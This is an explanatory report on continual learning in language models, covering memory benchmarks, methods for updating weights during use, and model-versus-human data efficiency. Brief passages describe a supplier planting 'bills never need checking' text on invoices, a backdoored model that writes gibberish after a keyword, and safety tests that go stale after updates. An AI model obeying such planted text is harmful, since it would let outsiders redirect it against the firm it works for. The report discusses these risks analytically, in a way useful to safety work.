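Asawa and colleagues conclude that simply keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. Their results for GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 support this on normalized reward, but on gain, the memory system Mem0 matched the full history. The margins of error are wide, at plus or minus 9.1 points for GPT-5.4 with its full history, so the order near the top is uncertain.

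Larger models sometimes improved less with experience than smaller ones. Opus 4.7 gained less than Sonnet 4.6, and with full histories, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.2% while the smaller and cheaper Gemini 3 Flash gained 16.4%. A benchmark that measured only final performance would not show these differences in improvement.

Gain can also mislead. On patient survival, Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the worst final result but the largest gain of any system, because its fresh-start result was even worse. In poker, it won about 317 big blinds (a standard unit of betting) over 120 hands when it treated each hand separately, but only 115 with its notes. Yet it did best of all the systems at predicting furniture sales. An average over the six tasks is therefore a poor guide to how a memory system will do on a particular job.

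### Clinging to mistakes and overreacting

Models commonly failed by forming a wrong belief early and keeping it, even when feedback showed that the resulting answers were wrong. In the accounts department, for example, a model that decided in week one that all pro forma invoices were duplicates would keep rejecting valid ones after the supervisor objected.

Some systems made the opposite mistake and gave their latest guess more weight than everything they had seen before. In the sales task, one agent decided it had overestimated demand for a king-size bed frame in New York, and forecast flat sales of about 230 a year until 2039. Its overall score fell slightly, from 0.945 to 0.936, but the score didn't show which products it had got wrong. In the next round it decided it had underestimated the same product, and forecast growth of 16% a year, from 321 in 2036 to 580 in 2040.

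Another agent had the right information and didn't use it. The survival task presents 20 sets of patient data, each with only some of the relevant variables, and the agent must estimate survival for 36 groups each time. Earlier sets had given the agent data on family history and cognitive tests. But on the fifteenth set, it decided that 28 of the groups came from "a different study schema", gave them all the same estimates, and earned almost nothing.

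To separate these problems, Asawa and colleagues split each system's gain into two parts. The first is the gain on the first problem after conditions change, when the system has only older experience to rely on. The second is the gain on the problems that follow, when it has had recent feedback. GPT-5.4 got almost none of its gain from the first part, whether it used its full history or ACE. The second supplier's invoice in month six is like that first problem, because nobody has recently reminded the model about pro forma invoices. GPT-5.4's overall gain of 20.1% therefore overstates how much experience would help with that invoice.

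The sequences are also short, from 12 problems to 120, and the researchers tested no method that changes a model's weights.

### Newer models

The public leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page still listed 12 systems in early July 2026. Sonnet 4.6 with its full history ranked first, with a slightly lower gain of 24.1%. The evidence on newer models comes from other tests.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) is the largest of them. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks, each with five assignments that build on one another. An agent must pass each assignment to reach the next, and it keeps its notes and skills throughout. In one task, it first lists the bug fixes that a team's computer chip is missing, and in the fifth assignment it writes a notice to customers about chips already sold. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 came first, passing 42.2% of assignments with one try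 at each and 47.7% when it got feedback after a failure and could try again. With the second try, it completed all five assignments in 28 of the 120 tasks, or 23%.

These results reflect both ability and learning. A system that learned nothing but had a steady 75% chance of passing each assignment would complete about 24% of the tasks (0.75⁵). The researchers acknowledge that isolating the effect of experience would require a matching run with the agent's memory reset before each task, which their main results don't include.

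Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, ran that comparison with five agents. The agents did machine-learning research, such as building a model to forecast traffic or electricity use. They worked through series of three to five related tasks, usually with 30 minutes per task to write code, try out solutions and choose a final one. One copy of each agent kept its conversation, files and code from task to task, while another started each task afresh. The tasks in a series had different data or targets, so an agent could not simply resubmit its previous answer. The study is therefore closer to the case of the second supplier than the bank experiment was, because the bank experiment repeated the same tasks.

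The researchers scored the first working solution and the final one. They also measured how soon an agent found good solutions, using

U = (1/B) · ∫₀ᴮ best(t) dt

B is the time allowed, and best(t) is the score of the best solution found by time t, or zero if there is none yet. For example, an agent that finds a solution worth 80 points after 6 of its 30 minutes, and never improves on it, gets 80 × 24/30 = 64. If it takes 15 minutes to find the same solution, it gets 40. The table shows the average advantage of the copy that kept its experience, in points out of 100.

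| Model | First solution | Search score U | Final solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +1.8 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +7.0 | +20.9 | +7.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +1.3 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −1.0 | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

Experience helped all five agents find good solutions sooner, but only Sonnet 4.6 ended up with clearly better ones. The experienced copies led by an average of 24 points a quarter of the way through the time limit, but by only 1.2 points at the deadline. Most of the benefit came from a quicker or better start. Kimi K3, for instance, produced its first working solution 9.2 minutes sooner. When Qin and colleagues removed the effects of the earlier start and the better first solution, and compared equal numbers of attempts, the experienced copies no longer had an advantage.

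Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did best from a fresh start, which may have left them less to gain. Their high starting scores are not evidence that newer models learn better. Most of the comparisons also rest on a single pair of runs. When the researchers repeated the experiment three times with GPT-5.6 Sol, its advantage on the search score varied by up to 7.1 points, about the size of the advantage itself.

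A smaller experiment tested whether the content of the experience mattered. Agents wrote cards summarising what they had learned, and fresh copies received relevant cards, cards from an unrelated series, or none. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the unrelated cards improved the final result about as much as the relevant ones. One explanation is that the cards contained general advice about running experiments. Highly specific cards could do harm, and in one case they led Sonnet 4.6 to keep using a weaker type of forecasting model.

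### The order of the work matters

Such results depend on how closely the tasks are related. In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) designed series of coding, online research and language reasoning tasks so that parts of earlier solutions would be useful later, and compared them with ordinary series not designed for such reuse. Memory systems differed clearly in how well they learned on the designed series but hardly differed on the ordinary ones, where memory often helped little and sometimes made an agent perform worse.

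Two other studies are consistent with this. *LifeMem* (2026) tested a memory system on the same tasks in different orders. With GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, the system scored 44.1 when related tasks were grouped together and 39.6 when the order was random. Waiting to store new experiences until there were five of the same kind recovered nearly half the difference. *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 100 linked subtasks in each of five fields. Working through them in sequence generally helped, but the benefit varied widely across models and fields.

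Office work is usually closer to the random order. A clerk might handle a supplier's pro forma invoice, a tax query and a colleague's expenses in one morning, and not see another pro forma invoice for weeks. The larger gains in designed series show that memory systems can reuse experience, but probably overstate how much the systems would improve in an ordinary job.

### Learning within one session

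CL-bench, a test with a confusingly similar name, comes from the Chinese technology company Tencent and Fudan University. Its "CL" stands for context learning. Each of its 1,899 tasks supplies new knowledge in the context window and tests whether the model can reason with it, according to Epoch AI's *CL-bench* page. The knowledge includes fictional legal systems and invented game rules, so a model cannot have memorised it in training. An answer counts only if it meets all the task's criteria.

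When the test came out, the best of ten models, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the tasks. That model is now several generations old, so the figure is a poor guide to current ability. The test resembles the experiment Byrnes proposed with linear algebra textbooks, although most of the invented rules probably don't build on one another as deeply. It doesn't measure improvement over time. In the accounts department example, it would be like testing whether the model understood the supervisor's explanation in week one.

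The best evidence that models can learn quickly within a session comes from ARC-AGI-3. The test puts an agent in an unfamiliar environment, much like a simple video game without instructions, and the agent has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the launch paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a best score of 0.50% in March. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. In September, OpenAI's new flagship model scored 62.7% using the same standard software that other models use, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

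A rise from almost nothing to 62.7% in six months is hard to reconcile with the view that language models cannot learn from the consequences of their actions. Some of the rise may come from training on similar games, but the model still has to discover each new environment's rules. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's features for managing the context window. Much of the model's shortfall under the standard conditions therefore came from lacking a better way to keep track of its session, which is partly a memory problem.

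ARC-AGI-3 does not test whether an agent retains what it learned after a session ends. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* treats learning that builds up over one session and then disappears as a separate level of continual learning, and success in a new environment shows this kind of learning. An agent could master a game on Monday and have to work out the same rules again on Tuesday. To measure retention, someone would have to test the agent again later, with any notes it had kept, and compare its performance with that of a fresh copy.

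Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of zero for memory storage in October 2025, but that score is out of date because models and their memory tools have changed a great deal since then. A new assessment under the same rules might still give a low score, since long contexts and searchable stores count as workarounds under those rules, and all the gains in *Continual Learning Bench* came from such methods.

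### How would a person do?

Of the tests of learning through experience described here, only ARC-AGI-3 includes a human result for comparison. People can solve all of its environments. Asawa and colleagues had experts spend about two hours per round of review checking that their tasks were realistic and learnable, but they don't report how well people do on them. Qin and colleagues compare each agent with a fresh copy of itself, and *Continual Learning Exam* compares AI systems with one another.

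Without a human result, nobody can say whether Claude Code's 44% on the database task is far behind a new employee or close to one. A person would also know nothing about the "prc" column at first and might keep using it after the prices had moved. Getting a human result would be inexpensive. A few analysts could answer the same 40 questions with a notebook beside them, while others each answered one question without having seen the database before.

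## Can a model's weights be updated while it is in use?

Researchers have several ways to update a language model's weights from what it reads or does. But as of November 2026, no laboratory has publicly shown a deployed frontier model (one of the most capable available) that learns an individual job this way. The closest commercial practice is pooled retraining, which updates a model with data from many users. Cursor has done this as often as every five hours for the model behind its programming tool. Most research on updating weights during use has involved models with fewer than 10 billion weights.

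### Training on the text as it arrives

In test-time training, a model treats the text it is reading as training data. As in pretraining, it predicts each token and adjusts its weights to reduce the error, so nobody has to label anything. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, limited a model's attention to the last 8,000 tokens, so that anything older had to survive in the weights. After every 1,000 tokens, the model made one update:

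W_new = W_old − η · (average gradient of the prediction error over those 1,000 tokens)

Here W stands for the weights that can change, and η is the step size. Only the last quarter of the network's blocks changed, and within them only the parts that process each token separately. Each changing part had a second, fixed part beside it to protect what the model had learned in pretraining.

Ordinary pretraining produces weights that predict well as they are, but these may not be the best starting point for further learning. Tandon and colleagues therefore trained a model for updating by letting it update itself on each training text, then adjusting its starting weights to reduce its average error during those updates. In a small demonstration using a network without attention, updating barely helped unless the network had been trained this way. With this training, it did almost as well as a network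 with full attention.

The main experiment used models with 3 billion weights, trained on 164 billion tokens. With up to 128,000 tokens of context, the method predicted text slightly better than full attention. At 128,000 tokens, it was also 2.7 times as fast, because the computation needed for each new token did not grow with the context.

At the 80,000 tokens a day assumed earlier for the clerk, 128,000 tokens is less than two days' work. Six months would take about 10,000 updates, compared with 128 for the longest text in the experiment. The method also resets the weights before each new text, so it replaces a long context window but doesn't build up skill from one session to the next. A firm could save the changed weights every evening, but the rehearsal prepares the model for single texts, not for months of updates. Predicting text is an indirect way to learn a job, since the supervisor's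 "don't pay this" counts for no more than the same number of words in a letterhead.

### Parts that learn at different speeds

Google's Titans design, from December 2024, pairs a larger model with a small memory network. According to the publication Transformer, the larger model stays frozen while the small network updates its own weights whenever something surprising happens. For example, the first pro forma invoice would change the small network more than the fiftieth ordinary invoice.

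Google extended the idea in November 2025 with Nested Learning, which treats a network as a set of learning problems, each updated at its own frequency. According to an IBM article, fast parts handle the immediate context, slower parts capture more stable patterns, and deep layers remain mostly fixed. Hope, a prototype based on Titans, beat a standard transformer on language modelling and common-sense reasoning in Google's tests. Hope and Titans also did better than several rival designs at finding a fact hidden in a long text.

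The design resembles Lampinen's proposal for networks whose parts update at different speeds. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, said that Google's results do not solve forgetting, although spreading updates over several timescales could reduce it. The tests measured prediction, reasoning and recall, so they are not evidence that Hope would get better at a job over its first six months.

### Writing its own lessons

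*Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) introduced SEAL, a method in which a model writes its own training material. After reading a passage, the model produces a "self-edit", which contains text to train on and sometimes settings for the training run. A program fine-tunes the model using the self-edit, then tests it with questions about the passage, which the model can no longer see. Reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to write self-edits similar to those that led to better answers.

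On SQuAD, a set of reading questions, this training raised accuracy from 33.5% to 47.0%. The model's own training material worked better than material written by GPT-4.1, so a model can learn to write material that suits it. Still, the model got more than half the questions wrong, and the passages were short enough that they could have been kept in its context window instead.

A self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the system. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up using a model with 8 billion weights, points out that both studies limited self-edits to training data and settings and kept the training procedure fixed. SEAL also takes a lot of computation to train, because scoring each self-edit requires fine-tuning and testing the model. The accounts department would need test questions with known answers for its lessons, and it would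 have none for many of those lessons.

### Changing a few hundred slots

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, tried to prevent forgetting by changing very little of the model. They replaced part of one layer with a memory of a million slots, each holding 1,024 trainable numbers. The model consults only a few of these slots for each token. When new material arrives, the method updates the slots that this material uses heavily and ordinary text seldom uses. It gives each slot a score:

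score = (slot's share of all memory use on the new material) × log[(B + 1) / (b + 1)]

B is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text (1,000 in the main experiments), and b is the number of those batches that use the slot. Suppose one slot accounts for 1% of memory use on the new material, but all 1,000 ordinary batches use it too. Its score is 0.01 × log(1001/1001), or zero, so it stays fixed. Another slot accounts for 0.1% of memory use on the new material, but only nine ordinary batches use it. Its score is 0.001 × log(1001/10), or about 0.0046, so it is a candidate for updating.

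The researchers taught a model with 1.3 billion weights 1,000 facts, one after another. They reworded each fact many times to fill a training batch and updated 500 slots per batch. Afterwards, the model's score on questions about other facts had fallen by 11%, compared with 71% for low-rank adaptation and 89% for full fine-tuning. It had also learned the new facts at least as well as models trained with those two methods.

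This is strong evidence that a model can absorb isolated facts without losing much else. Existing models would need the extra memory first, but *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added it to models after pretraining and also found little forgetting. It is less clear whether the method works for skills. A fact like "Supplier X bills twice" might fit in a few memory slots, but a habit of checking unexpected documents would affect how the model handles many kinds of input.

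### Moving a lesson out of the context window

Self-distillation trains a model to act without a note as it already does with the note in view. Suppose the model approves a pro forma invoice with a probability of 90% without the note about pro forma invoices, and 5% with it. Training gives the model the same invoice without the note and adjusts the weights to bring the probability down towards 5%. The model approves an ordinary invoice with a probability of 95% either way, so there is nothing to correct.

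A firm could run this procedure every night. Shenfeld and colleagues' findings suggest that the model should forget less than it would if trained on someone else's answers, because the target answers are its own.

Askell and colleagues tested only one long instruction. Six months of corrections would be harder to distill, because some would conflict and others would go out of date. The method also cannot teach the model to do anything it cannot do with the note in its context. If Patel is right that some skills cannot be written down, self-distillation from notes will not add those skills to the weights.

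### GPT-6 Astra's edits

*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, a blog post of 2 November 2026 by Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reported that GPT-6 Astra could usefully edit the weights of other networks. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, these networks were thousands of times smaller than Astra. The report led some observers to speculate about AI that rewrites itself, though Astra did not edit its own weights.

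The best-known edit repaired Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with about 0.8 billion weights that often repeated itself on mathematics problems until it ran out of space. Astra could analyse the weights with Python and run the small model in up to 50 rounds, but it did not use gradient descent. It traced the repetition to two layers and changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (IT Home) reports in *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」* that the model's score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Astra's best edit to another small model, which seldom repeated itself, raised the score only from 6.8% to 7.7%. The MIT researchers concluded that such edits can remove an obstacle to an ability a model already has, but may not be able to create a new ability.

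In *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (2026), Hu, Tang and colleagues had Astra make 16 attempts to improve models with 0.8 billion and 9 billion weights. One edit changed only 1,023 weights and raised the smaller model's mathematics score from 8.35% to 37.80%. Two more attempts at the same task gained 27.30 and 5.00 points. The larger model already did well on most of the tests, and its best gain on new questions was about 3 points. In six attempts, Astra found no edit it judged reliable and kept the original weights.

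Ordinary training can also fix the repetition. *A Bias in Disguise* (2026) describes adjusting 4,096 weights by gradient descent on 7,111 of the model's own answers, which took nine minutes on one chip. Astra's edit rarely ended the repetition when answers were capped at 4,000 to 8,000 tokens.

Astra can also write small networks from scratch. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that it could write one that plays the video game Breakout well, and found that this network worked like a program translated into weights. On handwritten digits, which are hard to recognise with simple rules, Astra's networks averaged 50% accuracy, compared with 97% for a trained network of the same design. The researchers also suspect that running a frontier model to write weights may cost more than training a small network.

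These experiments show that a frontier model can skillfully repair small networks, but they don't show a model learning from its own work. The digits result also suggests that writing weights by hand is a poor substitute for training when a skill is hard to state as rules.

### From a day's work to a changed model

Suppose the accounts department's model handles 80 invoices in a day. The supervisor corrects three of its decisions, and a supplier complains that last month's payment was late. The system would need five steps to learn from that day.

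The model first has to choose what is worth learning. The three corrections are obvious candidates, although one may be wrong or apply only to that day. The other 77 decisions are harder to use, because the supervisor may have agreed with them or never looked at them. Titans would prioritise surprising inputs, but these could include errors such as a misprinted invoice. No general method exists for distinguishing lasting lessons from one-off events.

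Next, the system turns each lesson into training examples. This works fairly well for facts, as Lin and colleagues' reworded statements and SEAL's self-written lessons show. To teach the rule about pro forma invoices, a model could invent bills from many suppliers. These would have to include ordinary bills that the firm should pay, or the system might learn to reject every bill.

The system must also assign credit, which means working out which decisions led to a good or bad result. This step is probably the furthest from a solution. A supervisor's correction identifies the mistake, but a late payment is harder to trace. It could have come from a misread date, an invoice filed under the wrong supplier or a delay at the bank, and the model may have made thousands of other decisions by the time the payment is late. Sutton's temporal difference learning and the value functions that Sutskever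 discussed both address delayed results, but neither man demonstrated them on months of office work.

Updating the weights is the best understood step. Existing methods include low-rank adaptation, replay and sparse memory fine-tuning, and a small update can take only minutes.

Finally, the firm has to check that the update didn't break anything else. It can test the new version on old invoices with known answers and reject it if the score drops. The test has to use examples that played no part in making the update. In one of Hu and colleagues' attempts, an edit to the larger model gained almost 30 points on the practice problems used to develop it but lost 0.35 points on new ones. Tests also catch only the kinds of damage they were designed to detect. If each nightly update had an independent 1% chance of causing damage that the tests missed, the chance of at least one such failure in 125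 working days would be 1 − 0.99¹²⁵, or about 72%. The firm could restore an earlier version, but only after noticing the problem.

### Separate weights, bad data and outdated tests

A chip that runs a language model spends much of its time reading weights from memory. If 50 customers share a model, the chip can read the weights once and use them to produce the next token for all 50. For a model with 70 billion weights of 2 bytes each, that means reading 140 GB. If each customer had a fully separate model, the chip would have to read 7,000 GB.

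Low-rank adaptation greatly reduces the memory needed to store separate weights for each customer. If each customer's extra weights amount to 0.1% of the model, 50 sets add only 7 GB to the shared 140 GB. Google already lets customers adapt its Gemini models this way, according to Transformer, which says each set needs about as much memory as a short phone video. But it also says the method suits small updates and cannot handle larger changes in skill. Separate weights therefore take little memory for minor lessons, but they take more as customers' models grow further apart.

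Bad data is more dangerous in weights than in notes. A supplier could write on its invoices that its bills never need checking. A frozen model might act on that claim for one session, but a model trained on the invoice could keep doing so in later sessions. Private data is also harder to control in weights. If the model writes a note about an employee's salary, the firm can delete the note or restrict who may read it. Once the salary is in the weights, the firm cannot simply delete it, and another employee might get the model to reveal it.

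Inspecting the weights does not yet solve this. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra the weights of two small language models and asked which one had a hidden fault that made it write gibberish after a certain keyword. Astra could read the weights but not run the models. It never identified the keyword, but it chose the right model in all ten attempts when the bad data had been present throughout training. When the fault came from later fine-tuning, which is closer to an update in use, it was right in seven of ten, which could easily be luck.

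Safety tests have a similar weakness, because they measure the model as it was on the day of testing. Developers rely on fixed weights because, as Goodhart told IBM, "If it worked yesterday, it should work today." Even a narrow update can change other behaviour. When Hu and colleagues tested a model that Astra had edited only for mathematics, its score for following instructions had risen by 12 points, but earlier studies found that fine-tuning on school mathematics could lower a model's safety scores. A developer could repeat a short set of tests after each update, but repeating a full evaluation every night for thousands of customers would be impractical. Notes can also change a frozen model's behaviour, but a person can read them.

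### Are usable methods waiting to be deployed?

A stronger version of the idea behind *Are we in a continual learning overhang* is that the methods already exist and only cost and incentives keep companies from using them. Some evidence supports this. Google and start-ups such as Trajectory already sell customised weights, small updates are cheap, and sparse memory fine-tuning greatly reduces forgetting. A company with a profitable frozen model also has good reason to avoid the risks of one that changes every night, so the lack of such a product doesn't prove that the methods fail.

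But if cost and incentive were the only obstacles, AI companies would probably use these methods on their own research first. A model that became a better researcher every month would be worth a great deal to them. Serving separate weights would cost less with only one customer, and the company could control the model's data. No company has announced such a system. This is only modest evidence that something technical is missing, because one may exist in secret and Amodei has hinted at unpublished progress.

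The experiments are stronger evidence. They show small models absorbing facts, or using a long text while they process it, but none shows a model improving its judgement from months of mixed, mostly uncorrected work. The claim is roughly right for facts and simple corrections, which a developer could probably start training into deployed models now. It is premature for whole jobs, because even with cheaper computing, a system would still have to work out which experiences to learn from and which of its decisions caused a late payment.

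## How much more data do models need than people?

Even a system that chose well what to learn would learn little from an accounts department if each lesson took thousands of examples. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, from June 2026, Patel doubts that developers have made training much more sample-efficient in the last few years. He thinks models improved mainly because developers gave them more and better data. He cites Epoch AI's finding that openly available models lag the best closed ones by only four months. Rivals can copy data by collecting a leading model's answers, but they cannot copy training techniques that way, so he infers that most of the progress comes from data. This evidence is suggestive at best, because rivals can also learn techniques by reading published research and hiring each other's staff.

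### Two hundred million words

Patel assumes that a person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour. Over 16 waking hours a day for 18 years, that comes to

2,000 × 16 × 365 × 18 ≈ 210 million words

The rate is plausible because it implies 58 million words by age five, close to the estimate of about 50 million cited in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026).

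A leading model trained on 10 trillion tokens would get about 50,000 times as much language as the 18-year-old, and one trained on 100 trillion would get about 500,000 times as much. Meta reported about 40 trillion tokens for Llama 4 Scout, a 2025 model, which gives a ratio of 200,000. Patel calls the gap "close to a million fold", which would take some 200 trillion tokens. That is within his own loose range of tens to hundreds of trillions, but at or beyond the upper end of what seems likely. All these ratios are a little too high because an English word is slightly more than one token on average.

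A bigger problem is that models and people do not end up with the same knowledge. A leading model knows some law, medicine and chemistry, and can write in dozens of programming languages. Nobody lives long enough to learn all of that, so we cannot observe how much reading a person would need. Some of the model's extra data therefore goes toward breadth, but we cannot tell how much from the count.

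### Did evolution or the senses supply the missing data?

Amodei explained the gap by saying that evolution had already done much of the brain's training. Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold the result. His figure of 3 GB for the genome is generous, since its roughly 3 billion letters come in four kinds and so take two bits each, or about 0.75 GB in total. A model with 5 trillion weights, Patel's rough figure for the largest, takes up 10,000 GB at two bytes per weight.

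This rules out the idea that children inherit anything like a trained network, but they could still inherit a short set of instructions that makes learning much faster. Patel thinks evolution probably found something like this, such as better signals for the brain to learn from. That would explain why models need more data than people, but developers would still have to find those instructions themselves to close the gap.

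The other common objection is that people take in much more than words. Patel estimates that with sight, sound and the other senses included, a person receives tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. If the figure is 100 billion, a model trained on 100 trillion tokens still receives a thousand times as much data. That gap disappears if raw signals are counted instead. If the eyes send the brain 10 million bits a second, they send about 3.8 quadrillion bits during the waking hours of 18 years, while 100 trillion tokens stored at 16 bits each come to 1.6 quadrillion.

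The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, considers the raw figure meaningless because most of the signal is predictable. Someone who sits in a room looking at a screen receives almost the same picture every second. Patel and Gwern both point out that blind and deaf people can be just as intelligent as anyone else. Blindness is the better test, because Byrnes estimates that vision makes up more than 99% of the data entering the brain. People blind from birth are not at the enormous disadvantage we would expect if the amount of data explained human intelligence.

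Patel's argument is weaker for deaf people. He says those who rely on signing and reading take in far less than 200 million tokens of language, but he gives no count, and a child in a signing household may take in plenty. People who are blind or deaf also have touch, movement and at least one other rich sense. Their abilities show that no single sense supplies the missing data, but not that a mind could manage without any of them.

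Gwern also doubts that children get better data by choosing it through exploring and asking questions, since they will watch the same video hundreds of times and often explore a new game more or less at random.

### Playing a game without the usual clues

The objection about prior knowledge has the best experimental support. For *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues built a simple game in which a character climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an enemy, takes a key and reaches a door. They gave players no instructions. They also made other versions, nearly all of which changed only the game's appearance, and recruited 120 new players for each.

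| Version | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects appear as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Background resembles platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Dangerous things look pleasant, useful ones dangerous | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| No two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Decoy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 | 20.2 |
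| All these visual clues about objects masked | 20 | 40 |

Knowing that a key opens a door helped players, but more general expectations helped them more, such as expecting distinct objects to be worth investigating and similar-looking things to behave alike. With everything masked, players moved almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the level. So many gave up that the researchers had to raise the pay, which suggests that the 20-minute figure understates the difficulty.

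The full game was too hard for the learning programs of the time, so Dubey and colleagues used a smaller one to compare people with a reinforcement learning agent that started with no knowledge. People needed about 3,000 actions to finish it, and 6,500 after the researchers changed its appearance to remove some of the clues. The agent needed about 4 million either way, so the change cut the human advantage from about 1,300-fold to about 600-fold. If fully masking the clues had slowed these players elevenfold, as it did in the larger game, the advantage would still have been about 120-fold.

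Even then, the players knew that objects fall and that the left arrow key moves a character left. No experiment can remove everything an adult already knows, so some of the remaining advantage may also come from prior knowledge. The agent is also from 2018, and newer ones need far less practice.

### Learning to drive

Learning to drive is the most popular example of human efficiency, but it draws on a lifetime of experience as well as a few lessons. Patel says a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice, and Byrnes says 30. The teenager has already spent 16 years, or about 93,000 waking hours, learning how objects and people move.

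Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles on public roads without a human driver, and Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion with the company's driving software switched on. The table converts these distances to hours at an assumed 30 miles an hour.

| Fleet | Hours on the road | Compared with 25 hours of practice | Compared with 16 years awake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 6.7 million | 270,000 times | 70 times |
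| Tesla | 330 million | 13 million times | 3,600 times |

Patel says that even with the 16 years included, the teenager needed at least a thousand to ten thousand times less data. The Tesla figure fits this, but the Waymo figure doesn't unless you add the billions of miles Waymo has driven in simulation. Both fleets' mileage is a poor measure of how much data their software needed, because companies don't train on every mile and many of the miles came after the software could already drive. A robotaxi also has to be much safer than a teenager who has just passed a driving test, and its network has to fit on a computer in the car.

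Byrnes accepts that comparing 30 hours of lessons with a fleet's entire record is unfair, because people start lessons with years of other experience. He therefore imagines a general learning algorithm that spends the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, then gets 30 hours in a real car. He says no known algorithm would then drive as well as a person. If one existed, he argues, somebody would have used it, because that would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did.

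One critic replied that the resulting model might be too big for a car's computer, and gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing algorithm could learn to drive from about two years of varied experience. Nobody has tried this. Byrnes's argument is the strongest version of the driving comparison because it doesn't depend on how one counts miles. But it relies on what nobody has built, so it is better evidence about current methods than about how hard the missing method will be to find.

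### Models with a child's share of text

The BabyLM Challenge, an annual contest that began in 2023, fixes the amount of text models train on and measures the skill they reach. The fourth round, described in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026), limits one track to 100 million words and another to 10 million. At Patel's rate, a child passes 10 million words before its first birthday and 100 million before turning nine.

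The best-known test, BLiMP, consists of 67,000 pairs of sentences such as "The suppliers send two bills" and "The suppliers sends two bills". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. Among the models that Bazin and colleagues reviewed, the best scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after training on 100 million. Individual people score about 90%. So far, the fourth round does not seem to have changed these results much. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English score posted when it was written was 80.75%, in the 100-million-word track.

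So a model trained on about as much language as a child encounters comes close to an adult on common grammar. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (2025) that some entries did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion weights, which had trained on far more text. The entries did worse than both that model and people on broader language tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) lists three models trained on 10 million words that scored between 49% and 51% on a test of basic world knowledge, no better than guessing.

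Models also struggle with rarer grammar. To turn "The clerk who is late has paid" into a question, a child learns to move "has" to the front. A learner that moved the first auxiliary verb ("is") would produce "Is the clerk who late has paid?" Small models trained on transcripts of conversations with children tended to follow this simpler, wrong rule. Children can form questions correctly by about age five, but in another study that Bazin and colleagues discuss, models did hardly better than chance at it, and raising the training text from 10 million words to 50 million did not help.

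The contest also favours the models by letting them reread the text. They usually go through it between three and ten times, so a model with a limit of 100 million words may process up to a billion. The organisers have defended this by arguing that people return to their memories, but Bazin and colleagues think it needs more justification. Bazin and colleagues also found no consistent benefit from training on speech to children rather than on Wikipedia, which suggests that the models aren't learning from it as children do. Changes in design have helped more. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil, 2026) reports better BLiMP scores from a form of attention that handles the relations between words separately from the words themselves.

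Perhaps the most important shortfall is in learning within a session. Charpentier and colleagues considered testing the models on some tasks by prompting alone, without fine-tuning or worked examples, but concluded that the models had trained on too little text for in-context learning to develop reliably. They cite research in which the parts of a network that continue a pattern from earlier in the text appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. That is 12 to 25 times what Patel's 18-year-old has heard and read. A child can learn a new word from a single explanation after far less exposure to language.

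### The cost of one more skill

All these comparisons start with a blank or nearly blank model. Total efficiency measures how much data a learner needs to get from there to general competence, while marginal efficiency measures how much more it needs to add one skill to those it already has. Marginal efficiency matters more to the accounts department, which would be using a finished model.

| | Person | Leading model |
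|---|---|---|
| From the start to general competence | About 200 million words, plus the senses | Tens of trillions of tokens or more |
| One more skill, learned to last | Often one teacher and some practice | By Patel's account, material from hundreds of experts |
| One more rule, for use today | One explanation | Often one explanation |

Patel uses the middle row to argue against the argument from evolution. Even if pretraining only makes up for what evolution gave people, a trained model should learn new skills from as little data as an educated person needs. Yet someone who can already program doesn't need 100 professors to learn another programming language. Similarly, models trained on millions of hours of recorded demonstrations still can't do complex, open-ended work with robots that a person can learn to operate within hours.

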